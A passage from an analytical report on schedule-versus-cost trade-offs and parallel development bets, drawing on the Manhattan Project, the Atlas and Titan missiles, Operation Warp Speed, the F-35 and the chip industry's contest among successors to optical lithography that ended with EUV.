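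The survey evidence has problems too. Managers may assume they had already run the project sensibly, which would rule out the free savings that Hawk and Pacheco-de-Almeida found. They also have little reason to admit to an outsider that the work could have gone faster for less. The curve excludes that possibility as well, because with a positive φ its cost always falls as the schedule gets longer. It therefore leaves out the salaries and rent that add up on a slow project.

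A U-shaped curve fits both sets of results better. Gaffney's slides sketch one for systems engineering, in which cost is flat over a middle range of schedules and rises when the schedule is shorter or longer than that. Gaffney, Valerdi and Ross (2009) connect the short side of the curve to Brooks's law, that adding people to a late software project makes it later, and the long side to Parkinson's law, that work expands to fill the time available. General Schriever's claim that the quickest approach is the cheapest is true on the long side, and Scherer's reply to him applies on the short side.

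On this reading, the surveys are better evidence of what an efficiently run project pays to go faster, while the oil and gas study is better evidence of how few projects are run efficiently. This would also explain why Teece found higher elasticities in large firms even though Hawk and Pacheco-de-Almeida found large firms better at speed. A firm that has already removed its delays is closer to the shortest possible schedule, where each further month saved costs more.

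That reconciliation is still a guess. None of these studies had what a clean test needs, which is projects whose deadlines moved for reasons unrelated to how hard the work was or how well it was managed. Wartime projects come closer than peacetime ones, but governments at war also change a project's budget, staff and priority.

### What a toolmaker can infer

Nobody appears to have published a time-cost elasticity for lithography machines or any other semiconductor equipment. The closest evidence comes from the product innovations Mansfield studied and the factories Teece studied, which are half a century old and mostly much simpler than an EUV machine. A toolmaker that wants a figure has to borrow one from these other kinds of projects. The next table applies the published estimates to a hypothetical ten-year, $1 billion tool project whose sponsor wants to finish a year early.

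| Estimate | Elasticity | Extra cost of finishing 12 months early ($ million) | Per month saved ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boehm, software | 0.72 | 79 | 7 |
| Low end of Graves | 1 | 111 | 9 |
| Median of Mansfield and colleagues | 1.75 | 202 | 17 |
| High end of Graves | 2 | 235 | 20 |
| Putnam, software | 4 | 524 | 44 |

The project spends $8.3 million in an average month, so at the middle of the range, each month saved costs roughly two months' spending. Teece's results suggest that the cost is towards the upper end for a new kind of machine from a large company. These figures don't apply to much bigger cuts, because the elasticity rises as the project nears its shortest possible duration. A sponsor who used the median to price a five-year schedule would expect to pay $3.4 billion, but it might be impossible to finish the machine in five years at any price.

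The most useful thing to find out is what the project is waiting for. If engineers are waiting for a budget decision, a purchase order or a vacant post, the project is probably on the long side of the curve, where removing the wait could save both time and money. Such a wait is worse late in a project because it holds up a bigger team. Lichtenberg found that contractors planned to put about 30 percent more effort into a project's next year than into its average year so far. Those plans tended to be too high, but the rising trend remained.

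The planned end date is a poor guide to which side of the curve a project is on. In Wood's survey of 73 programme managers, 18 percent said their end date came from adding up the tasks, while 58 percent said it came from the date when the system was needed. Wood explains that managers then fit the work to that date by overlapping tasks and planning optimistically. Of those surveyed, 82 percent reported overlaps with a moderate to high schedule risk.

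If the engineers are waiting for a mirror to spend two months beside a plasma, the project is already close to its minimum duration, and the published elasticities are of little use. Mansfield's managers described every way they could think of to speed up a project, including adding staff and overlapping stages. Evidence on overlap alone is thin. CNA, a research organisation that works for the US Navy, reviewed the literature on weapons programmes that start production before finishing development. It found only a few articles on whether this raises their costs, all inconclusive.

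Nelson's fighter example gives an idea of what parallel branches cost. The elasticity is slightly negative for the second prototype, about 0.35 for the third, 1.1 for the fourth and 2 for the fifth. A sponsor prepared to pay the rates Graves reported would build four or five prototypes.

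## What did wartime and other crash programmes gain from parallel approaches?

Wartime programmes give some idea of what parallel branches achieve when money is not the limit, because a government at war may pay almost any price to save a month. The most famous is the Manhattan Project, the American effort that built the first atomic bombs. Lenfle notes that Nelson used it in 1959 to illustrate his case for parallel development.

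### Five routes to one material

In 1942 physicists knew of two materials that could sustain the extremely fast chain reaction an atomic bomb needs, uranium-235 and plutonium. Uranium-235 makes up only 0.72 percent of natural uranium, and engineers have to separate it from the rest by a tiny difference in mass. Plutonium forms inside a nuclear reactor, and chemists extract it from the used uranium.

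According to Scherer, the US government at first backed five ways of making these materials, each expected to cost about $100 million. Gaseous diffusion pumps a uranium gas through a barrier with microscopic holes, which the lighter molecules pass through slightly more often. Electromagnetic separation sends a beam of charged uranium atoms past a magnet, which bends the path of the lighter atoms more sharply. A centrifuge spins the gas so that the heavier molecules collect at the outside. The other two were probably reactors, one using graphite to slow the neutrons and the other using heavy water. The US Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project* (2010), an official history, counts reactors as a single route and so lists four.

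James Conant, a chemist who helped lead the programme, wrote in the spring of 1942 that all five methods looked equally promising, but that their first production dates might differ by six months or a year. He warned that anyone who dropped a method at that point might be "betting on the slower horse unconsciously".

The experts' rankings over the next few months suggest he was right. In December 1941 the favourites were gaseous diffusion and the centrifuge. By the autumn of 1942 the electromagnetic method led, and the scientists on the committee in charge considered spending all their money on it until Conant dissuaded them. Weeks later, reviewers led by Warren Lewis of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ranked gaseous diffusion first and doubted that the electromagnetic method could ever produce enough.

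In November 1942 the government cancelled the centrifuge because vibration kept breaking parts of the test machine. It moved the electromagnetic method, gaseous diffusion and the graphite reactor to full-scale factories without the usual pilot plants. The wartime tests showed only that the centrifuge would not be ready soon, and Scherer adds that it later became the method poorer countries prefer.

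Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* gives the cost of building and running each plant through 1945, using figures from the Atomic Energy Commission's official history.

| Plant and method | Work began | Production began | Cost to end of 1945 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y-12, electromagnetic | February 1943 | early 1944 | 478 |
| K-25, gaseous diffusion | June 1943 | January 1945 | 512 |
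| S-50, thermal diffusion | mid-1944 | early 1945 | 16 |
| Hanford, reactors and plutonium extraction | August 1943 | around January 1945 | 390 |

The three Manhattan Project routes that went ahead in 1942 cost $1.38 billion, more than four times what their sponsors had expected. The project carried all three through the most expensive stage because nobody was willing to wait for the results that would have justified dropping one. Nelson later advised limiting parallel routes to cheap prototypes.

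### How the rivals became stages

Four methods eventually produced bomb material, but the government had not backed the fourth in 1942. It was added later because two of the others were failing.

Y-12, at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, had no pilot plant, so its operators found the faults in the factory itself. Tanks leaked and shifted under the pull of the magnets, welds failed, and the magnet coils short-circuited. General Leslie Groves, the Army engineer who ran the project, shut down the first production line in December 1943. The first four lines first ran together in April 1944, four months late.

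K-25 had a worse problem, because contractors were putting up its buildings before anyone could make a barrier good enough to go in them. In late summer 1943 the project's leaders gave up on having K-25 enrich uranium fully, and planned for it to reach about 50 percent uranium-235 and for Y-12 to finish the enrichment. By the following spring even 50 percent looked out of reach.

In late April 1944 Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, suggested thermal diffusion to Groves. In this method, a liquid uranium compound sits between a hot wall and a cold one, and the lighter molecules drift towards the hot side. Officials had looked at it in 1942 and decided it would take too long, but the physicist Philip Abelson had kept working on it for the Navy, outside the Manhattan Project.

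Thermal diffusion could enrich uranium only slightly, so it could not replace Y-12, but it could supply Y-12 with enriched feed. A machine that processes a fixed amount of uranium a day collects more uranium-235 when the feed contains more of it. Raising the uranium-235 content of the feed from 0.72 percent to a hypothetical 0.9 percent, for example, would increase output by about a quarter with no new magnets. Groves gave a contractor 90 days to bring a plant with 2,142 columns into operation, when Abelson's own plant had 100. The new plant, S-50, could be built quickly because it took its steam from K-25's nearly finished power station. S-50 cost less than 1 percent of the project's total.

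By February 1945 the planners expected the best arrangement to be a chain, with S-50 feeding K-25 and K-25 feeding Y-12. K-25's performance in April confirmed this. Lenfle uses the chain as an example of managers combining branches instead of choosing between them. He explains that they could combine the enrichment plants because all of them made the same product at different strengths, so one plant's output could feed the next without a redesign of either process. The uranium and plutonium routes had no such connection, and the project had to carry both to the end.

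Lenfle believes that chaining the plants very probably saved the uranium bomb. Production records only partly support this. Wellerstein's *Manhattan Project fissile material inventories* (2025) uses declassified files to reconstruct how much enriched uranium reached Los Alamos. Y-12 shipped about 77 grams a day in early November 1944, and at that rate the 64 kilograms in the Hiroshima bomb would have taken until December 1946. By June and July 1945 the rate was about 340 grams a day, though it had fallen in April and May, after S-50 started up. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* also credits better maintenance and chemistry at Y-12, and nobody can say how much of the rise came from the chain alone.

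### The second bomb design

Los Alamos also worked on two bomb designs in parallel. Its first choice was the gun, which fires one piece of bomb material into another so that together they are large enough to explode. The laboratory expected the gun to work for both uranium and plutonium, and concentrated on the plutonium version because a uranium version would then need only minor changes. A small group worked on a backup called implosion, in which explosives surrounding a ball of plutonium crush it inwards. Nobody had ever made such an explosion symmetrical enough to work.

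Plutonium atoms sometimes split on their own and release neutrons. If that happens too often, the reaction starts before the two pieces in the gun meet, and the bomb fizzles. The first samples, made in a particle accelerator, suggested that the gun was fast enough. In April 1944 Los Alamos received plutonium made in a reactor, which split spontaneously five times as often. Further measurements until July confirmed the higher rate, and Los Alamos abandoned the plutonium gun.

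For a few months in 1944, the Manhattan Project had a workable gun design but too little uranium to use in it, and was building a plutonium factory without a workable plutonium bomb design. Oppenheimer reorganised the laboratory around implosion in two weeks. He also arranged to wind down the plutonium gun work so that his staff could restart it within a month, in case the measurements that had ruled it out were wrong. The team settled the implosion design around the end of February 1945 and tested it successfully on 16 July.

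Implosion was a cheap backup. All of Los Alamos cost $74 million, 4 percent of the Manhattan Project's total, and implosion was a minor part of the lab's work until 1944. Without it, the $390 million spent at Hanford, the plutonium site in Washington State, might have produced nothing usable during the war.

Unlike Y-12 and K-25, the plutonium route had a pilot plant, with a small reactor that DuPont built at Oak Ridge and started in November 1943. Samples from it revealed the problem with reactor-made plutonium about nine months before Hanford made its first plutonium. Tests there also showed that one of the chemical steps planned for Hanford did not work, in time for DuPont to replace it. Results from accelerator-made plutonium had been misleading about the reactor-made kind, and more bomb designs would not have corrected them, because that required material from a real reactor.

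### Rival routes or overlapping work?

The Manhattan Project built its first bombs about two and a half years after President Roosevelt approved full-scale plants in December 1942. The parallel routes may not explain that speed, because the two bomb materials became ready at almost the same time. Los Alamos tested a plutonium bomb on 16 July 1945, and by the next day it had received just enough enriched uranium for one gun bomb. The United States dropped the uranium bomb on 6 August and a plutonium bomb on 9 August.

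With only the plutonium route, the government would therefore have had its first bomb within days of the actual date and saved the $1 billion that the three uranium plants cost. With only the uranium route, it would have had one bomb in August and no second until mid-September by Wellerstein's estimate, or late September if a straight line is drawn through his figures. Either route looks sufficient only in hindsight, because in the summer of 1944 each lacked something essential. More than half the project's budget went on insurance against that.

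Overlapping the stages saved more time. DuPont broke ground for the first Hanford reactor in August 1943. Waiting for the trial reactor to make plutonium would have delayed the start by about three months, and also waiting for Los Alamos to measure the samples would have brought the total delay to between eight and eleven months. The gain was smaller at Y-12. A pilot plant might have taken about nine months to build, as the trial reactor did, but going without one led to about four months of breakdowns. These comparisons are rough and assume a pilot plant would have caught every fault.

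According to the Department of Energy, this haste led to intermittent shutdowns and endless troubleshooting. These problems were tolerable because operators could repair the faulty equipment. A flaw in the physics of the process would have made a half-billion-dollar factory useless, and K-25 came close to that.

### Atlas and Titan

The first American ballistic missile programmes also combined parallel trials with trial and error, according to a paper co-written by Lenfle and quoted in Acquisition Talk's *The Manhattan Project did not follow so-called “best practices” for management* (2020). In January 1955 the Air Force hired the aircraft maker Convair to build the Atlas intercontinental missile, and that October it hired another, Martin, to build a second missile, Titan.

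Atlas and Titan differed where engineers were least certain. Atlas lit all its engines on the ground because nobody knew whether a large rocket engine would start reliably in the near-vacuum at high altitude. Its steel tanks were so thin that they needed internal pressure to hold their shape. Titan had stiffer tanks and a second stage that ignited in flight. The Air Force also paid competing firms to develop engines, guidance systems and nose cones, which cost far less to duplicate than a whole missile.

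Atlas first flew in June 1957, covered its full range in November 1958 and entered service in September 1959. Titan entered service in April 1962. Because Atlas worked, Titan did not make the first missile available any sooner. Had Atlas failed, Titan would have saved about three years compared with a replacement started only after the tests of late 1958. By the end of 1962, Minuteman, a cheaper solid-fuel missile, was also entering service, and the Air Force retired Atlas and the first version of Titan by 1965.

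Schriever, the general in charge, also used a method he called concurrency, in which his staff built launch sites and trained crews while engineers were still testing the missile. The first missile went on alert only ten months after the first full-range flight, less time than it takes to build a launch base from nothing. The builders then had to modify many of the sites as the missile changed.

### Operation Warp Speed

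In May 2020 the US government launched Operation Warp Speed to get a vaccine against Covid-19 into use within months. It backed six vaccines, two for each of three technologies. Moderna and Pfizer used messenger RNA, AstraZeneca and Janssen used a harmless virus as a carrier, and Novavax and a Sanofi-GSK partnership used proteins. Pfizer paid for its own development and took only a purchase order. The contracts came to more than $10 billion by the autumn.

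American regulators authorised the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines in December 2020, Janssen's in February 2021 and Novavax's in July 2022, but never authorised the other two candidates. A government that had picked one of the six at random would have had a one-in-three chance of a vaccine in 2020. Picking two that used the same technology would have left the chance at one in three, because both vaccines authorised that year used messenger RNA, while picking two that used different technologies would have raised it to two in three. This is a single case, and nobody knew the odds beforehand, but here backing different technologies was better insurance than backing two versions of the same one.

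The time saved by overlapping production with trials is easier to see. Companies made doses at government expense during the final trials, before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. American hospitals gave the first injections three days after the first authorisation. If the factories had waited for the results, those doses would have come months later. If the trial had failed, the government would have thrown the stock away.

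Money could not remove the rest of the schedule. Volunteers needed two injections three or four weeks apart, and regulators wanted at least half of them followed for two months after the last one. Recruiting more volunteers made infections accumulate faster, which shortened the wait for proof that the vaccine worked but not the two months of follow-up. Factories were also slow to reach full output. By the end of January 2021 they had delivered roughly 50 million doses, against a target of 300 million.

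### When overlap backfires

Overlapping development stages is useful when the later stage can be adapted to surprises in the earlier one, and such surprises are common in weapons engineering. Klein looked at 24 postwar American weapon systems and found that only three ended up with the engine first chosen for them. A company that began tooling up around the original engine would have guessed wrong on the other 21. Nine of the systems were associated with three or more engines at one time or another. Klein also studied six fighter projects more closely, and five of the airframes needed extensive modification before they flew satisfactorily.

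The F-35 fighter is the most expensive recent example. Its sponsors used parallel prototypes. Scherer mentions that two full-scale aircraft competed for the contract, and Lockheed Martin beat Boeing in 2001. The Pentagon ordered the first production aircraft in 2007, within about a year of when the first development aircraft flew and more than ten years before development flight tests ended in 2018.

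In late 2010, a ground test of the F-35 found cracks in a structural bulkhead after about 1,500 simulated flight hours, well short of the 8,000-hour design life. Lockheed Martin had to redesign the part and strengthen aircraft it had already built. In 2013 the US Government Accountability Office put the cost of such rework at about $1.7 billion over the first ten production batches. The Pentagon did not approve full-rate production until March 2024.

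The rework came from building the aircraft before fatigue testing had finished. The competition between two prototypes could not have prevented it, because the competition tested whether the designs flew well. That takes a few months of flying, while fatigue cracks appear only after many more hours.

### What a scanner shares with a bomb

Developing a lithography machine resembles these programmes in some ways. At the start, several kinds of physics might work, and experts are bad at ranking them. The gain from finishing early can also be very large. As with reactor-made plutonium, the decisive facts sometimes emerge only from hardware close to the final form.

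The Manhattan Project spent $21.6 billion in 1996 dollars, most of it in three years, while ASML spent its €6 billion over 17 years. By August 1945 the project had produced four atomic devices, which Brookings estimates cost an average of $5 billion each, also in 1996 dollars. A wartime government did not have to earn the money back or compete on price.

The Manhattan Project exploded three bombs, each of which had to work only once, whereas a scanner has to expose hundreds of thousands of wafers a year, for years, at a cost per wafer that the customer can afford. Klein observed that engineers make equipment reliable by running it until it breaks, fixing the cause and running it again under harder conditions. In radar, this serial iteration probably cost more than all the other development problems put together.

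The bomb plants went through the same process, but much of it came after the first bombs. Y-12 shipped about 53 grams of enriched uranium a day in October 1944 and 1,850 by December 1945. Hanford's output, by contrast, peaked in November 1945, and in March 1946 the operators shut down one of the three reactors to preserve its working life. The Army could leave the problem of reactor life until after the war, but a toolmaker would have to solve a similar problem before selling its first machine.

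Feeding the output of one approach into another is also harder in a scanner. In the Manhattan Project, uranium from one plant could go into another at almost any level of enrichment. In a scanner, the same mirrors must collect and focus the light from either of two rival sources, and the output of a weak source does not serve as input for a stronger one. Newspapers have compared China's lithography programme to the Manhattan Project, but the two are more alike in secrecy and state funding than in engineering.

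## What happened when the chip industry funded rival successors to optical lithography?

Chipmakers also funded several methods at once, over a much longer period than any wartime government did. From the 1980s on, companies and governments in the United States, Japan and Europe paid for at least five possible successors to optical lithography, which the industry called next-generation lithography (NGL), because they expected the existing method to reach its limit. A machine can reliably print features about as wide as the wavelength of its light, as Harriott of Bell Labs explained in *SCALPEL*, and changes to the mask and the light can reduce that to roughly half. Chip features were shrinking faster than toolmakers could shorten the wavelength. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, thought optics would "hit a wall at 130 nm in about ten years", according to Solid State Technology's *Industry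 funds DOE lithography development* (1997).

Resor (2001), in *Charting different roadmaps for lithography at Japanese litho firms*, wrote that for nearly 25 years the industry had expected optical lithography to reach its limit "any day". A US defence programme chose electron beams as the replacement in 1978, when the goal was one-micrometre features. In 2001, factories were still using light to print features less than a fifth of that size.

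### The candidates

Proximity X-ray lithography uses no lens. X-rays shine through a mask held a few micrometres above the wafer, and the mask casts a shadow the same size as its pattern. IBM bought a compact synchrotron to supply the X-rays and ran a full development facility from early 1992, while the Japanese telephone company NTT and the toolmaker Canon had their own programmes. Without a lens to shrink the image, the mask needed features as fine as the chip's, and engineers had no easy way to stretch the image to fit the layer below. IBM was printing one layer of a PowerPC processor with X-rays in April 1998. In *IBM using 1X x-ray lithography* (1998), The Chip Insider reported alignment errors of 50 nanometres on 150-nanometre features and guessed that few of the chips worked. IBM and NTT eventually decided that they could not solve the mask problems, and Canon announced in late 2000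 that it would end its programme the following year.

Electron projection uses electromagnetic lenses to shrink the image. In SCALPEL, the Bell Labs version, the mask is a thin membrane that carries the pattern in a heavy metal. Electrons pass through both, but the metal scatters them more widely, and an aperture further down blocks the widely scattered ones. Bell Labs printed 80-nanometre lines this way. But electrons repel each other, so a stronger beam gives a blurrier image. According to Harriott, the blur is proportional to the beam current raised to a power between 1/2 and 2/3. To reduce the blur by 30 percent for the next generation of chips, engineers would have to cut the current by 40 to 50 percent if they changed nothing else, which would slow the machine accordingly. He expected about 45 wafers an hour, which could be as little as half the rate of an optical machine. Nikon worked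 on a similar machine with IBM.

Ion projection replaces the electrons with much heavier charged particles. Siemens backed it, followed by a European programme that included ASML and Infineon, the former Siemens chip division. Its projected cost was $50 per chip layer, compared with more than $160 for writing the pattern directly with electron beams. However, reliable ion sources were large and expensive, and the beam current again limited the number of wafers an hour.

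Light with a wavelength of 157 nanometres was the cautious choice, because the machine would resemble the 193-nanometre model that toolmakers were already preparing for production. Its lenses had to be made of calcium fluoride crystal. Intel championed the technology, and all the main toolmakers planned to sell 157-nanometre machines.

EUV was further from existing practice because it used mirrors and a vacuum. When Hiroo Kinoshita of NTT presented his first images in 1986, his audience seemed unwilling to believe him. The same year, a reviewer of a Bell Labs proposal told the US government that silicon chips would never need 100-nanometre features. Researchers called the technique soft X-ray projection until 1993, when they renamed it, partly to distance it from proximity X-ray. By then Andy Grove, Intel's chief executive, had approved $200 million for it. But the masks had to be almost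 free of defects, and nobody had a bright enough light source.

### From fourth place to first

The US Department of Energy had funded a national EUV programme since 1994. When budget cuts ended it, Intel paid to keep the researchers together, then formed a consortium called EUV LLC with the chipmakers AMD and Motorola. In 1997 it agreed to pay three national laboratories $250 million over three years, which covered the full cost of their work. The consortium hoped to have an alpha tool, an early complete machine for researchers to learn from, within 36 months.

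Experts elsewhere in the industry were less keen. SEMATECH's task force ranked EUV fourth that year. Some attendees at its November meeting in Colorado Springs had hoped to cut a list of five options to two or three, but they did not succeed. According to Solid State Technology's *Sematech litho meeting* (1998), X-ray was the most developed, SCALPEL reportedly won an informal straw poll, and companies left intending to pursue at least four different directions. None of the projected costs came near the $25 or less per layer that factories were then paying, and several people mentioned Concorde, the supersonic airliner that flew well but sold poorly.

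Thirteen months later, about 110 SEMATECH representatives voted EUV the most likely successor, with SCALPEL second. EUV had no complete prototype then, and EUV LLC did not unveil one until 2001. But it had gained a funded programme led by the world's largest chipmaker, which was likely to be one of the first buyers. That commitment probably moved some votes, because toolmakers want to know that somebody will buy their machines. At a later workshop, the industry dropped the idea of choosing a single standard, according to Electronic Design. Participants rated EUV and electron projection best for features of 50 nanometres and below.

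ASML backed more of the rival technologies than most companies did. By June 1999 it had joined EUV LLC while also working on SCALPEL and taking part in the ion programme, as Photonics Online (1999) reported. That November it formed a joint venture, eLith, with the American equipment maker Applied Materials to turn SCALPEL into a product, with support from Lucent, Motorola, Samsung and Texas Instruments. The partners backed away within about a year, and ASML dissolved the venture in early 2001. ASML said it did so because EUV would serve more generations of chips and electron projection exposed fewer wafers an hour.

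Nikon pursued more options for longer. In 2001 it was developing 193-nanometre, 157-nanometre, electron and EUV machines at once, and expected the electron machine to be ready before the 157-nanometre one. It shipped the first electron machine to Selete, a Japanese research consortium, in June 2003. The planned speed was 30 wafers an hour on 200-millimetre wafers, equal in area to about 13 of the 300-millimetre wafers that factories were moving to. The industry expected optical machines to expose 120 to 150 of the larger wafers an hour. Nikon gave up on electron projection in 2005.

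The US government also shut Nikon and Canon out of the best-funded EUV programme by refusing to let EUV LLC license its technology to Japanese toolmakers. The consortium's former head later wrote that this had prevented strong competition in EUV. Linden, Mowery and Ziedonis (2000) cited the project in *National Technology Policy in Global Markets* as an example of how hard it is to balance political and economic goals.

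### What each branch cost

Nobody tracked total spending on the contest, and companies rarely publish what they spend on a single technology. The available figures are uneven.

| Approach | Documented spending | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Proximity X-ray | About $1 billion over the 15 years to 1997 | Canon stopped in 2001 |
| Electron projection | Unknown | ASML left in 2001, Nikon in 2005 |
| Ion projection | Unknown | Never reached chip production |
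| 157-nanometre light | Hundreds of millions of dollars by scanner makers alone, by estimates at the time | Intel left in 2003 |
| EUV | $200 million approved by Intel in 1992, $250 million from EUV LLC in 1997, over €6 billion by ASML across 17 years | Consumer products in 2019 |

Public money is harder to assign to a branch. DARPA, the US defence research agency, estimated that it had spent $1 billion on its advanced lithography programme between 1991 and 2005, or about $70 million a year. It supported SCALPEL and paid for a synchrotron for X-ray lithography. In Europe, the MEDEA+ research programme had a budget of €4 billion over eight years and devoted a quarter of it to EUV, according to Laser Focus World's *Europeans collaborate toward next-generation lithography*. In Spedding's *Routes to future chips converge on EUV* (2002), a member of the programme gave a much lower figure of about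 €40 million of European Union money over three years. The larger sum probably includes the companies' own contributions.

These early sums were small compared with what the industry spent on ordinary lithography. In 1998 NIST's *Semiconductor Lithography* put the American industry's spending on lithography research at about $800 million, most of it for near-term work. If that was a yearly figure, EUV LLC's $83 million a year was about a tenth of it.

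EUV became expensive after the rivals had gone. In 2001 toolmakers were quoting $15 million to $20 million for a machine, but the pre-production model that ASML shipped in 2010 cost $120 million. In 2012 ASML was short of cash and asked its largest customers for money. Intel committed $4 billion, and Samsung and TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, committed $1 billion each, in return for shares in the company. The $6 billion total was 24 times what EUV LLC had promised in 1997, not adjusted for inflation. The early stage of the contest therefore came fairly close to Nelson's recommendation to fund several cheap branches before a single expensive one.

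### How water beat a shorter wavelength

The industry expected to switch from 193-nanometre to 157-nanometre light around 2007. In early 2003 Intel concluded that neither the machines nor the masks would be ready. The main problem was the lens material, calcium fluoride, which splits light into two parts that travel at slightly different speeds. This effect, called birefringence, blurs the image. Engineers had assumed that stress in the crystal caused it and that a stress-free crystal would eliminate it. "That was wrong - the birefringence is there anyway," an Intel manager, Peter Silverman, said in *Lens problems scupper 157nm* (2003).

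Designers could cancel the effect by combining crystals in two different orientations. But turning powder into lens-quality crystal took about three months, and the discovery delayed development by 6 to 12 months. Intel needed development machines by the end of 2004 for production in 2007, and it dropped the technology in May 2003. The German lens maker Schott disputed the decision and said it could deliver by 2007.

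Nikon, Canon and ASML had each planned a 157-nanometre machine. All three machines relied on the same crystal, so developing them in parallel offered little protection against a flaw in it.

Chipmakers filled the gap with immersion lithography, which puts a thin layer of water between the last lens and the wafer. The formula for the smallest pattern a machine can print shows why that helps:

half-pitch = k₁ × λ / NA

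The half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next, and λ is the wavelength. NA, the numerical aperture, is the sine of the widest angle at which the lens focuses light on the wafer, multiplied by the refractive index of whatever fills the gap between lens and wafer. The factor k₁ depends on the process and cannot fall below 0.25 in a single exposure. Air has an index of 1, so the numerical aperture of a dry machine is always below 1. Water has an index of 1.44 at 193 nanometres, and later immersion machines reached a numerical aperture of 1.35. Equivalently, water shortens the light's wavelength from 193 to 134 nanometres, less than the 157 that the industry had been struggling to reach.

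| Method | Wavelength (nm) | Numerical aperture | Smallest half-pitch in one exposure (nm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 193 nm, dry | 193 | 0.93 | 52 |
| 157 nm, dry | 157 | 0.93 | 42 |
| 193 nm, immersion | 193 | 1.35 | 36 |
| EUV, first production machines | 13.5 | 0.33 | 10 |

As late as 2003, the industry's roadmap still listed 157-nanometre light, immersion and two electron methods as possible solutions for the 45-nanometre generation, and its editors had to add EUV in a correction. In January 2004 SEMATECH held a forum in Los Angeles to compare seven contenders, and industry leaders agreed on 193-nanometre immersion. IEEE Spectrum's *Lithography shootout leaves one technology standing* (2004) described the choice as conservative because it required much smaller changes to the manufacturing process than the alternatives.

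Immersion lithography took about three years to go from decision to planned production, because it reused the lasers, most of the mask technology and much of what engineers already knew about running the machines. By August 2004 researchers were presenting data from full-field prototypes. In December ASML agreed to deliver one of the first immersion systems to Applied Materials in early 2005, and the industry was aiming for production in 2007. Engineers still had to control bubbles and defects in the water, but the underlying system already worked.

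The five options that SEMATECH's experts discussed in November 1997 did not include immersion lithography, although some of the experts thought that 193-nanometre light might reach 100 nanometres. This omission supports Lenfle's point that sponsors rarely start with a complete list of options.

### A production date that kept moving

EUV stayed in the industry's plans, but its expected arrival kept getting later. Each row of this table gives the date by which people in the industry expected a machine fit for chip factories.

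| When people made the forecast | Expected date |
|---|---|
| About 1999 | 2004 |
| Early 2002 | 2007 |
| Late 2003 | 2009 |
| Early 2004 | 2012, if immersion went ahead |

In about five years, the expected date moved by eight. The first production machine actually came in 2013, and products in 2019.

The delays had two causes, and it is hard to say how much each contributed. One was technical. In 2003 the best light sources produced about a tenth of the power that a factory would need, and engineers also lacked defect-free masks, sensitive enough resists and optics that would last. The other was that chipmakers no longer needed EUV so soon. VerWey writes that extending the older technology reduced the urgency of EUV research. A chipmaker that could print its next generation of chips with water and familiar lasers had less reason to pay for an emergency effort on EUV. In this sense the success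 of one branch slowed another, an effect that Nelson's fighter example cannot represent.

Fewer programmes remained as the dates slipped. EUV LLC, which its members had extended from three years to six, closed in 2004, and SEMATECH took over some of the work on masks and resists. DARPA ended its lithography programme in 2005, the same year that several researchers declared EUV "headed for failure." In 2007 Nikon reported that its first two EUV machines would go to Intel and Selete. But Canon stopped developing EUV machines in 2009, and Nikon stopped in 2011, when development costs had become too high for it. ASML was then the only company still building EUV machines.

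Three regional programmes had once worked on EUV in parallel. EUV LLC, the Japanese consortium ASET and Europe's EUCLIDES covered many of the same subjects, including mirrors, coatings and light sources. From 1999 they met every year to compare results. This overlap helped EUV survive the loss of individual backers, which had happened more than once by 2011.

### Waste or insurance?

In a 2005 conference paper, *Lithographic technologies that haven't (yet) made it*, the electron-beam lithography pioneer R. Fabian Pease argued that the electron and X-ray programmes of the 1970s and 1980s had cost many millions of dollars and produced imaginative machines but failed to replace optical lithography. He wrote that a new technology has to be ten times better than an established one to displace it. He called the continuing work on EUV irrational and saw no prospect of anything displacing optical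 lithography in mainstream chipmaking within a decade (Pease, 2005).

His forecast was right, since EUV took another 14 years to reach products. His rule was less accurate, because chipmakers paid for EUV even though its advantage in exposure steps was less than four to one. ASML estimates that a 7-nanometre chip needs nine exposure steps with EUV, against 34 with the older machines.

Critics also have a good argument that the rival branches did almost nothing to bring EUV forward. Doubling IBM's spending on X-rays would not have made ASML's light source any brighter. There was some spillover. Canon said its X-ray research would give it a head start in EUV, and an Intel executive said in 1997 that the different methods shared much of their infrastructure. But Canon still fell behind and left the field. Nikon may also have lost time by spreading its effort over several machines, while ASML,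 which had dropped electron projection four years earlier, could use that time to work on EUV.

The argument for funding rivals as insurance starts from the 1997 ranking, because none of the three approaches ranked above EUV became a standard way of making chips. If SEMATECH had controlled all the money and cut its list to three, it would have dropped the eventual winner. Solid State Technology judged at the time that EUV would have disappeared as an option without the new consortium, because federal support had ended. *EUV LLC* (Gwyn and Wurm, 2008) also gives the programme much of the credit for EUV's survival, though Gwyn had managed the programme. The $250 million was a modest sum. Even after inflation, it would buy fewer than two of ASML's newest machines, at the $350 million each reported in 2023.

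Funders disagreed about which technology to back, which gave the industry insurance that nobody had planned. IBM backed X-rays, Lucent electrons, Siemens ions and Intel EUV, in several cases because the company had already invested in that technology. Resor thought this variety was a strength of markets. He warned that governments and consortia tend to settle on a single solution, and that the industry would have abandoned optical lithography far too soon if it had followed the 1978 programme's plans.

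EUV's success doesn't prove that it was the best technology. Intel could improve EUV's odds by funding it, so the ranking of the technologies and the result were not independent. Electron projection might have got further with the same money, but money could not have stopped the repulsion between electrons from getting worse as features shrink.

On balance, the insurance argument is stronger on whether the industry would have EUV at all, because paying for rival approaches protected chipmakers from choosing the wrong physics. That spending did little to shorten the step-by-step development of sources, masks, resists and complete machines that EUV still needed, so the waste argument is stronger on when EUV arrived.

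### New challengers

Investors are again paying for alternatives to ASML's machines. Substrate, an American start-up, wants to revive X-ray lithography, using a particle accelerator to make the X-rays. By November 2025 it had raised $100 million at a valuation of $1 billion. Its chief executive, James Proud, promised to cut the cost of making wafers dramatically and to compete with both ASML and TSMC. Hutcheson (2025), in *Substrate X-Ray Lithography*, scorned the press coverage, pointing out that the company had no product for sale.

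After inflation, Substrate's $100 million is about a fifth of what EUV LLC promised in 1997, and EUV LLC's money paid for a prototype that made no circuits. Substrate has shown images of fine printed patterns, but no independent measurement of its tool's alignment, defects or speed appears to be public. Those measurements matter more than the images because X-rays could already print fine lines in the 1990s. Hutcheson wrote in a 2015 Chip History essay, *Lithography tool and competitive transition history*, that X-ray lithography looked economically promising on paper but "never did the whole job."

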